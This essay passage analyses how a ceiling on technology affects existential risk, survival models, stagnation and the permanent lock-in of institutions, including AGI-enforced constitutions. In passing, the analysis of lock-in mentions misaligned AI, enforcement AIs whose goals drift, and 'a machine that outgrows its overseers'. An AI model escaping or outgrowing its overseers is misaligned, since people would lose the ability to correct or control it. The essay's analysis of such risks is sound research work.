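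A ceiling on technology ends transition risks from new inventions, but it leaves state risks in place. If $P$ is the chance of surviving all the transitions and $\delta$ is the annual risk afterwards, the chance of still being here $T$ years after the last invention is

$$P\,e^{-\delta T}$$

If the chance of surviving the transitions is 80% and the risk from then on is 0.1% a year, the overall chance of survival is 29% after 1,000 years and about 0.004% after 10,000.

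The level at which technology stops advancing matters because some technologies protect people from other technologies. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology appears and closes when people can afford an adequate defence. If no defence is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world is permanently vulnerable unless it changes how it is governed. A low limit on technology could have the same effect by stopping progress after a danger appears but before a defence does. For example, a world that had learnt to design pathogens, but could never learn to detect them cheaply or make vaccines quickly, would remain in danger indefinitely.

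If technology's ceiling is high, people would be more likely to reach whatever defences physics allows. They would also stop facing surprises, so a defence that worked once could keep working. But attackers would have the best possible technology too, and nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

### Less time in danger

Slowing down seems the obvious response to dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that it usually makes survival less likely. They start with a simple model of state risk, in which the annual risk $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. If $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances, the total risk over all time is

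$$X = \int \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA, \qquad S = e^{-X}$$

The second integral adds up the risk level by level. People who move through a level faster spend less time there, so they run less risk. Moving twice as fast through every level halves $X$ and changes the chance of survival from $S$ to $\sqrt S$.

In the next table, technology passes through three 50-year stages, with annual risks of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.2%, and then reaches a stage with no risk.

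| Path | Chance of surviving 50 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 95% | 74% | 74% |
| Twice the speed | 90% | 86% | 86% |
| Progress stops in the first stage | 95% | 37% | 0 |
| Progress stops in the second stage | 95% | 5.5% | 0 |

For the first 50 years, the faster path is more dangerous because it reaches the worst stage sooner. People living through that period could reasonably think the acceleration was a mistake.

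In this model, faster progress lowers the total risk whenever that total is finite, meaning that the world is already on course to become safe quickly enough. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. A permanent acceleration can help because it may reduce the risks fast enough to make the total finite.

Stagnation is the worst case because the risk then stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might have been lower then, but people would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biological hazards of the past century again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in catastrophe.

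The result assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a timetable of their own, so that

$$\delta_t = \frac{A_t}{(1+t)^2}$$

If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%, but if it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total risk is infinite and nobody survives in the long run. This seems to me the most realistic worry about the model, because laws and treaties don't automatically improve faster when technology does.

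Transition risk comes from each dangerous step rather than from the time that passes. Suppose the future contains ten dangerous experiments, each with a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 82%, whether they take a decade or a millennium, and the only way to improve it is to skip some or make them safer. If rushing raises the risk of each to 3%, the chance of surviving them all falls to 74%. The case for speed is therefore weakest for an event like the first launch of a superintelligence, where much of the danger may come from the launch itself.

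### Safety as a luxury

The simple model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, had suggested one, which is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In his model some people produce consumption goods $C$ and others produce safety $H$, and the risk is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,C^{\epsilon}H^{-\beta}$$

If $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are equal, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, so safety has to grow faster than consumption for the risk to fall. With moderate assumptions, the best policy makes the risk rise at first and later decline. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some claim that pollution follows it, rising as poor countries industrialise and falling once they are rich. Aschenbrenner also found that if a bigger economy adds a lot of risk and research runs into steeply diminishing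 returns, an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable.

The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes technology itself the source of danger. People choose what fraction $x$ of their technological capacity to use, so consumption is $C = Ax$, and the annual risk is

$$\delta = \bar\delta\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1$$

People could use less of the capacity by banning a risky process or spending money on detecting pandemics. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, and technology becomes 100 times better, they can hold the risk constant by using a tenth of the capacity, and would still consume ten times as much as before.

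How far should they go? Giving up 1% of consumption costs 1% of $C\,u'(C)$, which is $C^{1-\gamma}$ with the utility function that Jones used. It lowers the risk by $\beta$%, which is worth $\beta\delta V$ if $V$ is the value of the whole future. The best policy balances the two, so

$$\delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta V}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the annual risk people accept falls roughly in inverse proportion to their consumption. With $\gamma$ at 1 or below, the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and catastrophe is eventually certain. So long-term survival in this model depends on $\gamma$, the same parameter that made Jones's planner cautious about a singularity.

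Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology improves without limit. If it reaches a ceiling instead, consumption levels off, and the equation implies that the risk does too. In the next table, technology starts at the peak of the curve, where the risk is 0.1% a year, and improves by 2% a year until it reaches the ceiling ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = \gamma = 2$, and $V$ roughly constant).

| Ceiling, as a multiple of technology at the peak | Chance of reaching it | Annual risk there | Average time until catastrophe |
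|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 0.05% | 2,200 years |
| 1,000 | 87% | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 1 million | 86% | 0.001% | 100,000 years |
| 1 trillion | 86% | 0.00001% | 10 million years |
| No ceiling | – | Falls towards zero | 86% chance that it never happens |

Any finite ceiling makes a man-made catastrophe certain eventually, but a high one postpones it for a very long time. At the trillionfold ceiling, the remaining annual risk is below the upper bound of 1 in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite for natural dangers. The figures also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If $V$ were ten times larger, the planner would accept a tenth of the risk at any level of consumption, so patience can partly make up for a low ceiling.

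In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival.

These results assume a planner who acts for everyone. In a discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. If that is right, growth alone won't reduce the risk. Growiec and Prettner also note that the curve might not appear if coordination is lacking or if people lock in the values of AI systems too early.

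### Why high risk needs a safe future

Thorstad's objection is aimed at people who think that the present risk is very high and conclude that reducing it is astronomically important. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts with a constant risk $r$ per century and a constant value $v$ for each century that people survive. Someone who cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of survival by $fr$. Surviving is worth $v/r$, counting the present century and all the later ones people can expect. The benefit is therefore

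$$fr\times\frac{v}{r} = fv$$

If every century carries the same risk, cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. Removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century, because the same danger returns in the next. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less the higher the risk is.

The conclusion changes if people are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a period of high risk after which the risk drops. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century until the perils end. The value is measured in centuries like the present one.

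| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

(At one point Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.) The value is large only if the period of peril is short and the later risk is very low. He thinks neither is likely without a special reason. If technology has made the world dangerous, we might expect more technology to make it more dangerous.

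Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting risk to fall and finds all of them weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser. He replies that people who say this rarely explain how it would happen or how much it would help. A world government, for example, would make leaders answer for more people, but some countries already contain over 5% of humanity, so their leaders' constituencies would grow at most twentyfold.

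The second reason is the Kuznets curve. Thorstad called Aschenbrenner's model probably the best argument for a time of perils, but objected that it treated consumption as the source of risk, when most of the feared dangers come from technology. The newer model answers that objection, but it doesn't fully answer his further objection that safety research can itself be dangerous. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, whereas in the model people can always lower the risk by giving up some consumption. He also doubts that governments will spend the right amount, since every country would prefer the others to pay.

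The third is settling space. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 10 million. But engineered diseases and hostile machines could travel between planets, so the risks wouldn't be independent. Thorstad accepts that distances of many light years might eventually protect people, but settlement on that scale would take millennia, and humanity would be unlikely to survive that long at a risk of 20% a century.

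Commenters on the EA Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* question whether the fall in risk is as surprising as Thorstad suggests. One pointed out that people have survived for a very long time, so the risk must have been low for most of history. On this view, anyone who thinks the risk is high now already believes in one large change, and a second change back to normal isn't obviously less likely than a permanent increase. Another replied that the risk would stay high under many patterns, such as a steady rise or slow oscillation, and the first commenter conceded part of the point. A third expected technology to have an upper limit, so that even a risk that wandered at random would probably settle down. That seems right, but the risk could settle at a high level as easily as a low one.

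In the same discussion, Thorstad wrote that, in most models, avoiding eventual extinction requires the risk to fall exponentially or faster. That condition is stronger than necessary. If successive risks were one in 36, one in 49, one in 64 and so on, they would fall more slowly than any exponential, but the chance of surviving forever would still be 83%.

### Superintelligence as a way out

Many people who think the risk is high expect AI to end it. The wiki entry *Duration of the time of perils* lists the researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting this. Aligned AI (AI that does what people want) could block threats from unaligned AI and, acting as automated police, enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects the world to move between arrangements until it reaches a stable one.

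His last point can make survival likely without any gradual decline in risk. Suppose that every century brings a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of reaching a permanently safe arrangement. One of them has to come first, and the chance that it is safety is

$$\frac{20}{20+10} \approx 67\%$$

The arrangement would have to be extremely safe, since even a risk of 0.01% a century would eventually end it. It would also have to last, and what makes institutions permanent is a separate question.

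Thorstad leaves this argument out. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he mentions that superintelligence might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, but he says the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. The published version, *High risk, low reward*, has the same footnote. A paper can reasonably limit its subject, but in 2022 Thorstad concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false", and he can't establish that without addressing the reason many of its defenders find most convincing. The published version claims only that the hypothesis is not well supported, which fits his argument better.

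Thorstad could fill the gap with his case against the singularity hypothesis, but that case also weakens the pessimism he argues against. He acknowledges that many pessimists attribute much of the risk to misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Someone persuaded that AI will never become very powerful should lower their estimate of the danger as well as their hope that AI will rescue us.

His challenge is strongest against a position between these two, on which AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not to prevent one. A low ceiling on AI's abilities could lead to this outcome. Helping a small group make a virus might take much less ability than watching every laboratory in the world, and if machines stopped improving somewhere in between, people would have the danger without the protection. A higher ceiling would make the protection possible, but people would first have to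 survive building the machines that provide it, and then keep those machines from becoming a danger themselves.

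## Whether a ceiling makes outcomes permanent

Extinction is irreversible whatever the limits on technology are. But anyone who claims that a catastrophe with survivors is permanent has to explain what would stop later people or machines from inventing a way out of it.

Even human extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle the area. If both chances were exactly half, the area would stay empty in one case out of four. Humanity's own loss would still be permanent, but the total loss would depend on how good the replacements were.

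### Three catastrophes with survivors

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk lists three kinds of existential catastrophe besides extinction. He defines all three in terms of technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows.

In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, level off, or keep collapsing and rebuilding. Continued technological progress rules out the first two by definition, and it rules out the third if each recovery gets further than the last. But this definition of stagnation assumes that technology has a ceiling. Without one, even a civilisation that improved forever would never be mature, because there would be no maximum to approach. Bostrom can't have meant to call that stagnation, so without a ceiling the term has to mean that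 progress stops for good.

In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Examples include a tyranny and a civilisation of brilliant machines that have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys what they produce. If technology could still advance, a new invention might bring down the tyranny, but it wouldn't help the machine civilisation, because nobody there would want anything to change. Further progress can reverse a catastrophe only if someone wants to reverse it and has the means to try.

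Bostrom's remaining kind of existential catastrophe is subsequent ruination, in which a civilisation reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later destroys them, perhaps in a war. A new invention couldn't be the cause, because a mature civilisation has none left to make. If technology kept advancing, there would be more ways to ruin a good civilisation, but also more ways to repair the damage. At maturity, the survivors would know that recovery was possible because their ancestors had already built everything once. The ruin would last only if something stopped them from rebuilding, such as a victor who didn't want them to.

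### When invention stops

New technology has often overturned established powers. Cannon made castle walls much less useful, and the printing press helped Protestants spread ideas that the Catholic Church had contained until then. This kind of upheaval ends at technological maturity, because nothing important is left to invent. MacAskill adds that it should become rarer well before then, as people run out of things to invent.

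A ceiling on technology makes any arrangement more durable, but not permanent. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling each year, and new technology accounts for nine-tenths of that risk. Once technology stops advancing, the risk drops to 0.1%, and the government lasts 1,000 years on average instead of 100. To last for millions of years, it also has to deal with everything else that brings governments down.

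Death has been the most reliable of these other causes. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, after Mary had died, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Forethought uses the two queens to show how often rulers try to entrench their beliefs, but the example also shows how easily a successor could undo that work.

Advanced technology might remove this brake. A ruler could live indefinitely, either through medicine or as software. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government, police and army with copies of himself. Even rulers who died could choose the next generation's values, since most new minds would probably be AI systems whose values were set by their makers. In that case a dictatorship might need little surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely approve of it. People might also edit their own minds. A religious believer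 could choose to be certain forever, whatever evidence came later.

A government doesn't need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that can count on holding power for only ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then uses the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that the government has a 5% chance of falling in each period. After $n$ periods, it has ruled for $10(2^n-1)$ years with probability $0.95^n$:

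| Periods | Years in power | Chance of lasting that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 20 | 10 million | 36% |
| 27 | 1.3 billion | 25% |

The government eventually falls, but it has a one-in-four chance of lasting longer than complex life has existed on Earth. If the chance of falling also halved from one period to the next, the government would have a 90% chance of ruling forever. The assumption that each period of power secures one twice as long is hard to justify. Many past rulers who held power for ten years tried to secure the next 20 and failed.

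### A lead that keeps growing

New technology threatens established powers mainly when outsiders get it first or use it better. If one government controls the machines that do the research, it gets every important invention first, so rapid progress strengthens that government.

With exponential growth, a fixed delay between two rivals gives the leader a fixed advantage. With hyperbolic growth the advantage keeps increasing. On Chalmers's timetable for speed, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the infinity. If a rival is $L$ years behind and the leader has $\tau$ years left, the leader is ahead by a factor of

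$$1+\frac{L}{\tau}$$

A six-month lead puts the leader 5% ahead when ten years remain before the singularity, 50% ahead when one year remains, and at seven times the follower's level when one month remains. MacAskill therefore expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, even if nobody is far ahead when it begins.

Rivals catch up once the leader reaches a ceiling, so the lead becomes permanent only if the leader first uses it to disarm them, take control of them, or claim resources they can't take back. If the leader does so, a ceiling can preserve the concentration of power that rapid growth made possible.

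Space is the resource that matters most here. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking it, whoever settles it first can keep it. Several powers could divide the galaxy this way without a world government, and the division might last as long as the stars. The owners could still trade systems or give them away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one. If systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest at the time of the first launches would benefit most, and if systems were auctioned, the richest would. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until somebody invented a better way to attack, but at technological maturity there would be no better way left to invent.

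### A constitution that machines enforce

The most detailed case for permanent institutions is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if people could not have predicted its long-run form before then, but can afterwards narrow it down to far fewer possibilities. A locked-in feature can still change; for example, a society could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and busts.

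Their argument is about what would be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Suppose the world's main powers agree on a set of values and want an institution to uphold them indefinitely.

They first have to store the values without losing anything. Paper decays and scribes make mistakes, but machines can copy digital information exactly and correct the errors that creep in. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and that once a year a machine compares the copies and restores any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, two have to flip in the same year to cause a permanent error. In a terabyte of data, which is $8\times10^{12}$ bits, that would happen about 24 times a year. With nine copies, five have to flip together, and the chance of that for any one bit is

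$$126\times(10^{-6})^5 \approx 1.3\times10^{-28}$$

The chance of a permanent error anywhere in the file over a billion years is then about one in a million, whereas without the six extra copies the file would decay constantly.

People can disagree about what a text means even when it is preserved exactly. American judges still argue about the meaning of the Constitution, which was written in 1787. The institution could avoid this problem by storing, along with the text, an AGI that understands the constitution in detail and wants to uphold it. When a hard case comes up, officials could load the original AGI and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

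The institution then needs loyal enforcers. If machines serve as the police and the army, their designers can make all of them obey the constitution and watch for anyone building machines that don't. The enforcers would have to learn as circumstances changed, and learning could alter their goals, so the stored original would inspect them regularly and replace any whose goals had changed.

Finally, the institution has to survive accidents. The calculation about nine copies assumes that they fail independently, but one fire could destroy all nine if they were in the same building. Copies on different continents, and eventually around different stars, would survive almost any natural disaster.

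Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this is possible, not that anyone will do it. By their account, the institution could still end in two ways. An outside force could overwhelm it, such as a hostile alien civilisation or the universe running out of usable energy, or it could decide to stop because of its own values.

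### What could break it

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Crooked Timber, 2022), Eric Schliesser objects that the scenario needs the great powers to agree, which he finds utopian in a century of worsening climate change. This is a good objection to the case as Finnveden and his colleagues stated it, but they were describing a sufficient condition, and an institution might become permanent without all the great powers agreeing. MacAskill's later work describes other routes. One country could win outright, or it could lock in its own institutions and keep a share of global power. Two rivals could also sign a treaty and build enforcement machines that both had inspected, but this would require people to read an AGI's goals from its inner workings, which nobody can yet do reliably.

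Value drift is a more fundamental difficulty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that an AGI's goals would be easy to preserve if they were kept in a separate file, but they note that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If an AGI's values are like that, new experiences might occasionally shift them. They propose reloading the original AGI, which works as long as the original can still understand the world. For example, Madison's ghost could rule on freedom of the press but would struggle with a dispute over the voting rights of software copies.

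This problem depends on whether there is a ceiling. If technology reaches one, the world eventually stops producing new kinds of situation, so a mind that has stopped learning can cope. If growth is endless, the original mind keeps facing new situations and has ever more capable machines to inspect. Eventually it either learns, and risks changing, or approves things it doesn't understand.

The centre also can't supervise distant settlements, because a message takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so it has to trust the machines it sent. If there are ten billion settlements and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of drifting from its original values, about ten will drift, and the chance that none does is 0.005%. But if defence is easy, neither the rebel settlements nor the rest can conquer the other side, and the likely result is a patchwork in which most places keep the original values.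 Wars between settlements would be much more disruptive if attackers had the advantage.

The people in charge could also choose to reopen their decisions. A dictator might give up power, and a constitution might include procedures for changing it. MacAskill accepts both possibilities but isn't optimistic. He argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be cruel and can avoid anyone who disagrees with them. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no ruler who had taken power and immediately hired moral philosophers to help change their ideology, though he knew of many who had immediately tried to lock theirs in.

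Well-meaning rulers could do great harm as well. In the same interview, MacAskill imagined ancient Rome developing AGI when its elite saw nothing wrong with slavery and enjoyed watching people die in the arena. He thinks people today have better moral views than the Romans did, but are still far from the best ones. A sincere attempt to preserve today's values might therefore make a terrible mistake permanent, such as mistreating conscious software.

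Permanence can protect good outcomes too. Shulman hopes AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, which would require the same means of enforcement as a tyranny. MacAskill suggests that if the United States builds the first superintelligence and its institutions keep their liberal values, the American founders might turn out to have steered the distant future the way they wanted. His personal estimate, which nobody has a way to test, is that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

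### If growth stalls early

Progress might stop early either because technology has a low ceiling or because people stop advancing before they reach a high one. Only the second can be an existential catastrophe. If physics or the nature of intelligence allows nothing much better than the present, humanity loses no potential by staying where it is. Discovering such a limit would be bad news, but it wouldn't make the future any worse.

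MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that progress could stall because research is getting harder and birth rates fall as countries get richer, which eventually leaves too few researchers to keep progress going. He also worries that stagnation would change a society's values. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes his suggestion that people would have less economic reason to think critically, and that hierarchy and conformity would spread. MacAskill mentions a hypothesis that the Islamic Golden Age ended partly because an anti-scientific religious ideology helped political elites entrench their power. Historians have other explanations, including the Mongol invasions, so this is weak evidence that stagnation keeps itself going.

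Geruso and Spears (2023), who study population, reply that the population of a world with low birth rates would keep shrinking rather than level off. If the whole world reached and kept the fertility rate of the United States, births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million a year by 2350, a number last seen in the ninth century. If the same share of people worked in research, there would eventually be about a seventh as many researchers. On these figures, stagnation through low fertility can't be permanent, because either birth rates recover or humanity slowly dies out. AIs that could do research would change the calculation completely, but if progress stalled this way, people presumably never managed to build them.

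Other stalls might end too, because one successful society could be enough to restart progress. If there were a 5% chance of that happening in any century, the stall would last 2,000 years on average, and the chance of its lasting 10,000 years would be 0.6%. Those centuries would be hard if people were stuck with dangerous technology and poor defences, but brief compared with a billion-year future. A stall would be permanent only if something defeated every attempt to restart progress. Exhausted resources might prevent a restart after a collapse, which is why MacAskill wants people to leave some fossil fuel in the ground so that survivors could rebuild industry. A world government that banned research might also prevent one.

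Some critics reject the idea that a comfortable plateau could be a catastrophe. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* complains that longtermists would rank a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years alongside nuclear war. Under Bostrom's definition, such a world could belong in the same category as extinction. But the category covers losses of very different sizes, and a long paradise would be far better than no future.

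Whether the loss counts as drastic depends on what the missing technology would have been used for. With Jones's utility function and a $\gamma$ of 2, a fixed population that stayed at today's American consumption forever would miss at most a seventh of the possible value, which hardly seems catastrophic. But if the technology would have let $10^{38}$ minds live around other stars, a permanent plateau on Earth would lose almost all of the possible value. Someone who doesn't think it matters whether those extra minds exist can agree with *The New Republic* here without disputing any physics.

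### One world government, three futures

Suppose a world government takes power while technology is doubling every year. Each year, the government has a 1% chance of falling to someone using a new invention and a 1% chance of falling for any other reason, such as a revolt or a disputed succession. These invented numbers illustrate how the ceiling changes the outcome.

With a high ceiling, growth continues for about a century. After that, no new inventions threaten the government, and mature technology lets it reduce the other dangers to one in a million a year. With a low ceiling, growth stops after three years. New inventions no longer threaten the government, but its machines never become good enough to replace human soldiers and officials, so the other dangers stay at 1%. With endless growth, the government reduces the other dangers after a century, as it does with a high ceiling, but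 new inventions keep threatening it.

| | High ceiling | Low ceiling | Endless growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving the first century | 13% | 36% | 13% |
| Annual risk after that | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of surviving another 1,000 years | 99.9% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| What could remove it | A hidden flaw in its machines, aliens, its own decision, or the end of usable energy | Revolt, the death of a ruler, bad decisions, disasters or civil war | An invention it fails to control, or a machine that outgrows its overseers |

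The government is most likely to survive the first century if the ceiling is low, but it then has almost no chance of becoming permanent. With a high ceiling, the early years are more dangerous for it, but a government that survives them should last about a million years on average. Opponents of such a government would therefore have most of their opportunities while technology was still changing quickly.

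Endless growth protects people less than the table suggests, because the government could reduce the danger that new inventions pose to it. If it controlled research well enough to halve that danger every century, starting from 1% a year, its chance of never falling to a new invention would be about 13%. It could also ban research altogether. It would give up further growth, but with no rivals to overtake it, it might accept that. A government already far ahead of everyone else could then stay in power by imposing its own ceiling, even if nature had set none.
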